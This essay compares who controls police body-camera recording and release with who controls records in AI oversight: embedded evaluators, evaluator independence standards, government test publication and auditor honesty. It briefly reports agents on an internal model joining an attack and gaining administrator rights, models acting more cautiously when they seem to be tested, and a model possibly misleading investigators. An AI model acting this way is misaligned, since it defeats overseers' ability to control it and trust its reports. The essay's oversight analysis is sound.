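The main evidence that it matters who controls the record button comes from the ten trials in which cameras had, on average, almost no effect on force. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) tried to explain why force had fallen at some sites and risen at others. Every department had agreed to rules like Rialto's, but many did not follow them. The rules required officers on camera shifts to film every encounter from the moment they left the car, and officers on other shifts to use no cameras.

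Ariel and colleagues classified the sites using two kinds of evidence. Some departments told them that officers could decide when to record. The cameras also logged every recording, so the researchers could look for breaches. They counted a breach when a shift without cameras had a minute of footage or a camera shift had no footage.

| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts | Standardized difference (95% interval) |
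|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as instructed | 3 | 160 | 37% lower | −0.35 (−0.61 to −0.08) |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but used no cameras on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher | +0.39 (+0.14 to +0.65) |
| Chose when to record on any shift | 4 | 1,647 | No clear change | +0.01 (−0.13 to +0.15) |

The last column gives the difference between the two kinds of shift, divided by the usual variation in the data. The gap between the fall at sites where officers followed the rules and the rise at sites where they chose when to record is almost four times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

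At the four sites where officers could film on any shift, the trials were in effect comparing shifts with cameras to other shifts with cameras, and were very unlikely to find a difference. Those sites had 78% of the officers in the ten trials, so the average effect is weaker evidence against cameras than it looks.

### Why the comparison is weaker than the trials

Within each site, a lottery decided which shifts had cameras, so the 71% rise in reported force on camera shifts at those three sites is an experimental result. But departments were not randomly assigned to follow the rules. A department that makes its officers record probably also reviews the footage and disciplines people over it. If that supervision caused the fall in force, compulsory recording might achieve nothing in a department where nobody reviews the footage.

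Two of the three sites where officers followed the rules were also tiny, with 22 and 23 officers. The published data give both the same population, number of shifts and officer hours, so they may be parts of one force. A sergeant can supervise 22 officers much more easily than the 870 at the largest site, where officers did not follow the rules.

Tense encounters could also distort the classification, because they affect both how much force officers use and whether they record. Suppose a site happened to have more fights on its camera shifts than on its other shifts. Officers would have used more force on those shifts with or without cameras. They might also have failed to record in the confusion, and the researchers could then have classed the site as disobedient. A site with unusually quiet camera shifts would have looked obedient and shown a fall in force. Luck of this kind could produce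 the published pattern even if cameras did nothing. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it doesn't affect a department's statement about its own policy and it tends to even out over hundreds of shifts, though the two tiny sites had only 134 each.

The measures were also crude. A camera shift counted as compliant if it produced a single clip, so an officer who filmed one encounter in ten looked as obedient as one who filmed all ten. Ariel and colleagues also measured force per arrest, which can rise without any extra force. Ten uses of force in 200 arrests is a rate of 5%, but if officers with cameras make only 150 arrests, the same ten uses give a rate of 6.7%. In an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, officers without cameras were more likely to make an arrest, though Lum and colleagues found no consistent change across studies.

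Ariel and colleagues offer two guesses about why force rose. Officers who can choose when to record may tend to switch the camera on when an encounter is already turning violent, or switching it on at that moment may anger the person being filmed. Only the second guess could explain the result, because the lottery should have spread violent encounters evenly over both kinds of shift, and choosing to film them would not have created any more.

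Later trials don't fit the theory well. Officers in Santa Catarina left most dispatches unfilmed and still used much less force, while Washington's officers filmed a great deal with no clear change in force. Neither trial was designed to test discretion. A trial of discretion would use a lottery within one department to assign some officers to film every encounter and let others choose which to film.

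### When officers press record

*Officer Discretion and the Choice to Record* (Newell and Greidanus, 2018) reviews earlier research on when police officers turn on their cameras and reports a study, lasting more than three years, of officers' attitudes in two Washington state departments. The earlier research suggests that officers record more when the rules require it. Recording declined under a policy that left the decision to officers, especially among those who had not volunteered for a camera. Another study found that recording also depended on whether bystanders, witnesses or supervisors were present. In some departments compliance fell over time, so a strict rule may need continued enforcement.

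Officers may leave a camera off for reasons other than hiding something. In one of these studies, they recorded less often when a victim was present, and someone who has just been attacked at home may not want the video in a public archive. Newell and Greidanus therefore want clear rules that encourage recording but allow for privacy. They also suggest that officers may be less willing to record if the public can easily obtain the footage, so a generous release policy could reduce the amount of footage available.

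A privacy exception also gives a dishonest officer an excuse to switch the camera off. Many departments try to limit this by requiring officers to state a reason on camera first. A supervisor can then at least compare the reason with what happened next.

### Taking the choice away

Some cameras start recording automatically when an officer draws a gun, arms a Taser or turns on the patrol car's emergency lights. This takes the decision away from the officer and gives it to whoever chose the triggers. A holster sensor will not detect a punch or a lie about why the officer stopped a car.

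Another device, the pre-event buffer, saves what happened just before an officer pressed record. The camera films continuously on standby but keeps only the last 30 seconds or so, usually without sound. In January 2017 a Baltimore officer, Richard Pinheiro, put a bag of drugs in a can among some rubbish, walked away, switched on his camera and went back to find the bag. The buffer had saved footage of him putting it there. He said he had been re-enacting a genuine discovery, but a court convicted him of fabricating evidence in 2018. The footage survived only because he pressed record to film the find. If neither the officer nor an automatic trigger starts a recording, the camera overwrites everything.

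Penalties give officers a reason to turn on their body cameras. In July 2017 a Minneapolis officer shot and killed Justine Damond, an Australian woman who had called the police, and neither he nor his partner had turned on a camera. The department tightened its rules within weeks. But internal discipline depends on supervisors, who may prefer that no footage exists.

The legal scholar David Harris, whom Newell and Greidanus cite, would have courts impose the penalty for failing to record. If an officer failed to record without a compelling reason, the court would accept the defendant's version of events unless no reasonable person could believe it. A missing video would hurt the prosecution instead of helping it. This rule would protect people who end up on trial, but not someone whom the police beat and released without charge, unless courts also applied it in lawsuits against the police.

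The Brazilian state of São Paulo took this choice away from its officers, then gave some of it back. From 2021, many of its military police, who carry out ordinary patrols, wore cameras that filmed the whole shift. Pressing a button added sound and a sharper picture. In May 2024 the government of Tarcísio de Freitas, who had been sceptical of cameras, invited bids for 12,000 new ones that would record only when an officer or a control room started them. The government said that constant filming drained batteries and filled expensive storage with footage nobody used. Critics feared that officers would leave the cameras off when it mattered.

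That December, after several notorious acts of police violence, Freitas admitted he had been wrong about cameras. The president of Brazil's Supreme Court, Luís Roberto Barroso, ordered the state to keep recording continuously until it had shown that the new system worked. In May 2025 the court approved a settlement between the state and its public defenders, which allowed the new cameras with extra safeguards and raised their number to 15,000. The control room can start a camera remotely, a camera that starts recording can trigger others nearby, and recording resumes if an officer stops it during an incident.

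Officers could not stop São Paulo's old cameras from recording. The new ones have to be started, which several people and devices can do. The new system's value depends on how often all of them fail to start a recording when one is needed, which is hard to measure without continuous footage. Dispatch records can show that video of an emergency call is missing, but not that video is missing for a stop that an officer made on his own initiative and never reported.

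### Who starts the record in AI oversight

An AI company can usually decide when outside evaluators arrive, what they examine and which logs still exist by then. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test of finished products would not have covered it.

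Planned tests can also give a misleading picture of ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the identity it presented to models while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, although the effects were small on average. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, therefore wants auditors to sample what models do when nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors could use both methods, but sampling ordinary use requires logs, so a company can prevent it by deleting its logs early.

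Some researchers want evaluators to stay inside the company, much as São Paulo's first cameras ran for the whole shift. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessment would start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Continuous assessment makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient week to be evaluated, but the company could still keep evaluators away from a project it doesn't want examined unless the evaluators' contract covers that project.

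Overseers make similar choices about what to record of their own work. An evaluator could run ten tests and write up only six. A company's safety team could decide that an alarm was not an incident and so needed no file. Evaluators could deposit a list of planned tests with a third party, much as Yokum and colleagues published their analysis plan before their trial in Washington. A company's servers can also log every query an evaluator sends to a model. Like an automatic trigger, this would not rely on anyone remembering to start it. But if only the company holds the log, the company can use it to embarrass a harsh evaluator and ignore what it shows about a friendly one.

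### The conditions that evaluators set

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires that the company being tested not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

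If evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves, they keep the record of their own conduct, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. The critical blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several missing questions. The checklist covers staff who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not those who recently left it or are discussing a job there. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but a less open evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

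He also points out that AEF-1 does not explicitly bar control by a competitor, although the evaluator must disclose any stake a competitor holds. Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no published evidence shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Some of these gaps look easy to close. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

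AEF-1 appeared before companies had promised to let evaluators work inside them. In September 2026 the heads of several companies called for such arrangements, and on 18 September the forum responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Governance* puts the number of signatories at more than 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

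- **Independence.** AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company hosts more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and any redactions have to be quick and limited to a few purposes, such as security and privacy.
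- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report must not lead to a vindictive lawsuit or leave the evaluator without money.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff alone. Companies may still protect data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The access condition would do the most to reduce a company's control over the record, because evaluators who can search the same systems as senior staff don't need to know which file to request. Disclosing what evaluators could access would also show readers which parts of the company nobody had examined. But the five conditions don't specify who decides when an assessment starts or how long companies must keep their logs, and even an evaluator with full access can't examine a deleted log. The signatories call their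 list incomplete.

Companies have adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. A company that breaks such a promise risks little more than criticism, unless a law gives auditors a right of access.

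### What OpenAI gave its investigators

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood Research carried out before any of these agreements, shows in detail how a host can shape the record. METR had already described the access that investigators of such incidents need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. What OpenAI provided, as Greenblatt describes it, met some of those needs:

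| What METR said investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run the models involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board from July 7 to July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
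| Checks on training data | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

The investigators received most of those transcripts after their first visit. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July, and OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search suited a study of the break-in but could miss agents that used the message board without joining the attack. The investigators questioned the selection in a first report to OpenAI and pointed out gaps in a second. OpenAI invited them back after each report. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, which it found by searching for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors to estimate how much was still missing.

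OpenAI cooperated more than it had to, and the investigators thanked it for that. But they could not search its infrastructure and had to request each set of data, which is hard when you don't know what exists. OpenAI also chose the period the data covered, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI says agents had gained administrator rights over the system behind the message board by 19 July, and it copied the board's contents the next day. Agents could have altered the messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days and could not rule it out.

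Even the transcripts the investigators had were too long for them to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about agents running on the same model. OpenAI helped by raising the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, but investigators with better access to data still depend on the company's tools if they have no independent way to read it.

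The investigators kept a better record of their own conduct than most overseers do. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms of the work, and their report lists the dates of each visit, what they requested and what they never received. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The earlier versions that went privately to OpenAI might show what they softened, if anything, but the public has only the final version.

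## Who decides what the public sees

The public sees only a small part of what police cameras record. The department that employs the officer usually keeps the footage, and in most American states it also makes the first decision about releasing it. AI overseers often have similar control over their test results and rules. A court may eventually overrule them, but by then the record may have lost much of its value.

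### How police departments hold footage back

Public-records laws generally let police withhold material that could interfere with an investigation. This makes sense in the first weeks, when witnesses who have seen a video might change their accounts to match it. But the exception lasts as long as the investigation does, and officials decide when that ends. Texas police can also withhold records of a case that ended without a conviction. The rule protects wrongly accused people, but departments have also used it when a suspect died in custody and so could never be convicted. In North Carolina, body-camera footage has not been a public record since 2016, and only a judge can order its release to the public.

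That law determined what people saw after sheriff's deputies killed Andrew Brown Jr. in Elizabeth City, North Carolina, in April 2021. Officials first showed his family a 20-second clip. A judge refused to give the footage to news organisations but let the family watch about 20 minutes out of nearly two hours. In May the district attorney announced that the shooting was justified and played extracts at his press conference. Reporters who had not seen the rest could not check whether his selection was fair.

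In Chicago, officer Jason Van Dyke shot seventeen-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times on October 20, 2014. The police said that McDonald, who was carrying a knife, had kept approaching the officers. A patrol car's camera had recorded him walking away from them. In April 2015 the city agreed to pay his family, who had not sued, $5 million on terms that kept the video confidential during the criminal investigation. The city also cited the investigation when it refused reporters' requests for the video. Brandon Smith, a freelance journalist, sued the city, and in November a judge ordered the video's release, partly because other agencies, not the police department, were conducting the investigation. The city released it on November 24, thirteen months after the shooting and a few hours after prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder in 2018.

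By then the city's lawyers, state prosecutors, the FBI and Chicago's police oversight agency had all had access to the video, and none had acted publicly for a year. This is awkward for supporters of confidential oversight, because these bodies had different loyalties. The chief prosecutor said she had already decided to bring charges and that the release only changed the timing. She may have been right, but it is hard to believe the deadline had no influence on an investigation that ended the same day.

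Some governments have since taken part of the decision away from the police. Chicago adopted a policy in 2016 of releasing such videos within 60 days, with one possible extension of 30 days. California has generally required release within 45 days since 2019, although departments can wait longer if release would substantially interfere with an investigation. A deadline doesn't determine how the video is presented. Los Angeles and many other departments publish edited videos in which someone introduces the footage, plays the emergency call and freezes the picture to point out a weapon. This helps viewers follow a confusing scene, but it also gives them the department's explanation before they have formed their own.

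For *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (2023), the investigative news organisation ProPublica looked at people killed by American police in June 2022 and found 79 cases with body-camera footage. About a year and a half later, the police had released footage in 33 of them, or 42%. ProPublica also reported that departments had withheld footage from the agencies that investigate police misconduct, so even overseers who work in confidence had trouble getting it. The count does not show whether departments released the videos that favoured them, because that would require watching the footage from the other 46 cases.

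### What the camera leaves out

Even a complete video shows an event from one position, and the position affects how viewers judge it. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 participants that compared reactions to the same incident filmed by a body camera and by a dashcam. Some incidents were staged and others came from real police videos. People who watched the body-camera version were less inclined to think the wearer had acted on purpose.

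Part of the explanation is that a body camera points away from its wearer. Viewers see the suspect's face and perhaps the officer's hands, whereas a dashcam can show the officer's whole body. The less viewers could see of the wearer, the less intent they attributed to him. The experiments with real footage can't show which camera gives the more accurate impression, because nobody knows for certain what the officer intended. But a department that has both recordings can make an officer look less culpable by releasing only the unedited body camera footage.

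Psychologists had found a similar effect in recorded confessions. In experiments that Daniel Lassiter began in the 1980s, viewers who saw only the suspect judged the confession more voluntary than those who also saw the detective. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports that people judged a violent act as more deliberate when they watched it slowed down. Showing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

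The best protection is to release the footage from every camera. After Memphis officers fatally beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023, the city released footage from three body cameras and a camera on a pole above the street. The body cameras shook and pointed in every direction while officers shouted at Nichols to show his hands. The pole camera had no sound, but it clearly showed officers holding him while others kicked and struck him. Someone with only the body-camera footage could have mistaken the beating for a struggle with a man resisting arrest.

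### Which test results the government published

An agency that tests AI models makes similar choices about which models to report on, which results to include and what to compare them with. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then its testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, many of which it had not published. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because CAISI tests models that companies have not yet released.

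On June 2 President Trump signed an order that created a new process for reviewing advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names one of these officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

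The pause limited what the public could learn but not what the government could. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

CAISI kept publishing, however. On July 17 CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST, which houses CAISI, later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance on evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

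But all three models are Chinese, and the centre seems to have published no comparable report on an American model since the pause. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The shift away from publishing reports on American models may have begun before June 2026, so the pause may not have caused it.

The Kimi K3 report also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never became able to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did in an average of 20. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited the report as proof that the United States was still ahead.

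The same figures could have supported a warning about American models, since a model that is better at hacking can do more damage if misused. The two most successful models completed the whole simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. The text does not name the American models. It reports that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is a sensible way to measure ability, and UK AISI and CAISI disclose it, but it means readers can't tell whether the American safeguards would have worked any better.

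### What Representative Khanna asked

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, pointed to another omission in a letter to Lutnick on August 13. He cited press reports that CAISI's latest assessments no longer included findings on whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat the party's talking points (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had directed CAISI to test for both and publish the results "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported censorship in the models of one Chinese company.

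He also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why it had lost two directors since April. He wanted a reply by September 1. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

Khanna belongs to the opposition, and his evidence for the omission came from the press. Findings of censorship would have made China look bad, so the omission also doesn't fit the theory that officials published whatever did. The Kimi K3 report was a preliminary study of hacking, so it may not have included tests for censorship. Officials may also have wanted the centre to concentrate on security, and they could easily have given either explanation.

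### The framework

The order of June 2 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and use it to set the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, and then let selected "trusted partners" use the model before everyone else. The order did not call for the framework to be classified.

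On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not disclose the framework even though it was unclassified. The official said that if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

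The next day officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details and that the order did not require publication. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive for secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. In September a coalition of 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

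The tests are voluntary, but the government had already shown it could act without a company's consent. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes on June 12 to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on a power it had never used to control access to an AI model. Officials first let a group of trusted partners return to Mythos 5, without saying who the partners were or how they had been chosen. They lifted all the controls on June 30.

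Without knowing the criteria officials applied, outsiders can't tell whether the June directive was a safety measure or a punishment. Officials may have had good security reasons, since Anthropic itself had restricted an earlier version of Mythos, and Forlini reports that the government and the company strengthened security before the models returned. Anthropic also wasn't the only company affected, since OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. But the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, calls this kind of treatment retaliation.

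### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get those criteria. On August 7 it sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act to four agencies: Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the export-control bureau and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the participants' names, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also requested records on GOLD EAGLE, a programme through which the government and companies share information about software flaws.

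Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to answer its request quickly. Developers release new models every few weeks, so officials could apply the framework to several of them before the agencies answered an ordinary request. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to extend the legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE depended. But Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that three weeks after the request, no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up. Only Cairncross's office had addressed the substance of the request, and it said that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

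In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the group and the administration also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents. On October 30 Cairncross's office, answering for all four agencies, told Protect Democracy that it was withholding everything it had found. Cairncross was also reportedly one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

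In such lawsuits, agencies usually provide an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises this one, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; a cybersecurity law; privilege |
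| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The government said that releasing the information could cause "grave damage to national security". The cybersecurity law protects threat information that companies share with officials. The claim of privilege covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. About the 28 messages, the government said it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

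Some of these grounds for withholding the seven-page framework are more convincing than others. The privilege for internal deliberation normally protects drafts and advice, not a finished policy, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow even after a records request if a senior official takes part. Bot Mutiny's account leaves both possibilities open.

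The case for withholding the names of trusted partners is stronger. A developer has a commercial reason to hide its customers from competitors, and foreign spies might target a business that had early access to a model with strong hacking skills. But the records containing these names are also the most relevant to favouritism. Releasing them would not settle the matter, because the messages name only the partners that officials approved. The original customer lists would also be needed to find out whom officials turned down.

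The index revealed a little. The first message it lists about trusted partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the written rules. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed to the draft executive order. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The index is a modest example of the publicity about secrecy that Dennis Thompson recommends.

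No court seems to have ruled on the exemptions by early December 2026. A judge could read the framework in private and decide whether the government's reasons are sound, which would be a form of confidential oversight. American judges tend to defer to officials on national security, but they can at least check whether a document contains what an agency claims it does.

### When part of the record misleads more than none

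Suppose a police department has 100 videos of shootings, and 30 of them show misconduct. If it releases none, people have to rely on complaints, court cases and witnesses, and might guess the true rate fairly well. If it releases 42 genuine videos, all favourable, anyone who takes them as typical will conclude that officers never misbehave, which is further from the truth than what they might have guessed without the videos.

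Viewers could protect themselves by asking why the other videos are missing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this suspicion can lead the holder of the records to release all but the worst. If everyone knows that a record exists and that its holder can release it, people will assume that a missing record is worse than average. The holder then gains by releasing every record that is better than people assume, which makes the remaining ones look worse. In the example, the department would release all 70 favourable videos, and people could infer that each of the other 30 showed misconduct.

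This reasoning fails when the holder might have a legitimate reason for secrecy. If privacy rules prevent the department from releasing 28 of the favourable videos, 58 are missing and only 30 of them, or 52%, show misconduct. Outsiders cannot tell which 30, so a dishonest department can hide its worst videos among those that an honest department would also withhold. Withheld videos are weaker evidence of misconduct when legitimate reasons for withholding them are more common.

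Officials have many legitimate reasons to keep AI testing secret, which makes it easier to withhold results for bad reasons too. Someone who reads only CAISI's recent assessments might think that dangerous abilities and weak safeguards are mainly a Chinese problem. CAISI could reduce this risk by listing every evaluation it has completed, with the date, the developer and whether it published the result. The list would show how many of the 40 or more evaluations concerned American models. It could leave out models until they were released.

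Some of the security reasons for secrecy are much stronger than any a police department can offer. A police video shows something that has already happened, and blurring faces resolves many of the objections to releasing it. But a test report may describe a weakness that attackers could use the same day. If the government published its threshold for covered models, a developer could keep a model just below it to avoid review.

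These arguments apply best to test methods and unrepaired weaknesses. They are less persuasive for a summary of results, because the British and American testers published one for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's target date for letting anyone download the model. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If that was safe to publish, officials need a specific reason to withhold a similar summary about an American model that stays on its developer's servers. They may have one, since the strongest American models are better at hacking. CAISI also depends on American companies to volunteer their models for testing, and some might stop if it published embarrassing results, whereas it can test a downloadable Chinese model without the developer's cooperation.

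Outsiders can partly make up for missing test results by running their own tests once a model is on sale, much as bystanders can film an arrest on their phones. But they can't reconstruct how officials chose the trusted partners, because only the government and the companies have those records. Delay also does more harm here than it did in Chicago. The McDonald video was still good evidence against Van Dyke after thirteen months, whereas a decision about early access to a model matters mainly in the few weeks before its release. Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks for an answer to its request and received none of the 60 pages.

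## What makes auditors report truthfully

The camera trials studied patrol officers, who meet the public every day, alone or with a partner. A large city has hundreds or thousands of them, and the department can count complaints and uses of force. Even with 1,922 officers, the Washington trial could not rule out a 10% fall in the use of force. Only a few organisations oversee AI companies, and each makes a small number of important decisions a year, most of them technical, so no trial of AI overseers could come close to the police trials in statistical power. If a lottery put two of OpenAI's four outside assessors under extra scrutiny, there would be a one in six chance that those two proved stricter than the other two even if the scrutiny had no effect.

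The size of the cameras' effect is therefore a poor guide to how much watching AI's overseers would help. The camera programmes' failures are more relevant, because they depended on who controlled the recordings.

Auditors are a closer comparison because, like AI evaluators, they are organisations that judge technical matters, and most get their income from the companies they check. Researchers can also measure their honesty directly by sending someone else to repeat the audit.

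### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

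But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and tried to pay as little as possible. They reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 of them to the new system, and the rest stayed under the old one.

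Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

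Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of the plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

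The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 31 points, and even the low end is a fall of more than half. This is firmer evidence than any of the camera trials produced. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

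Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. The reform therefore changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting honest firms.

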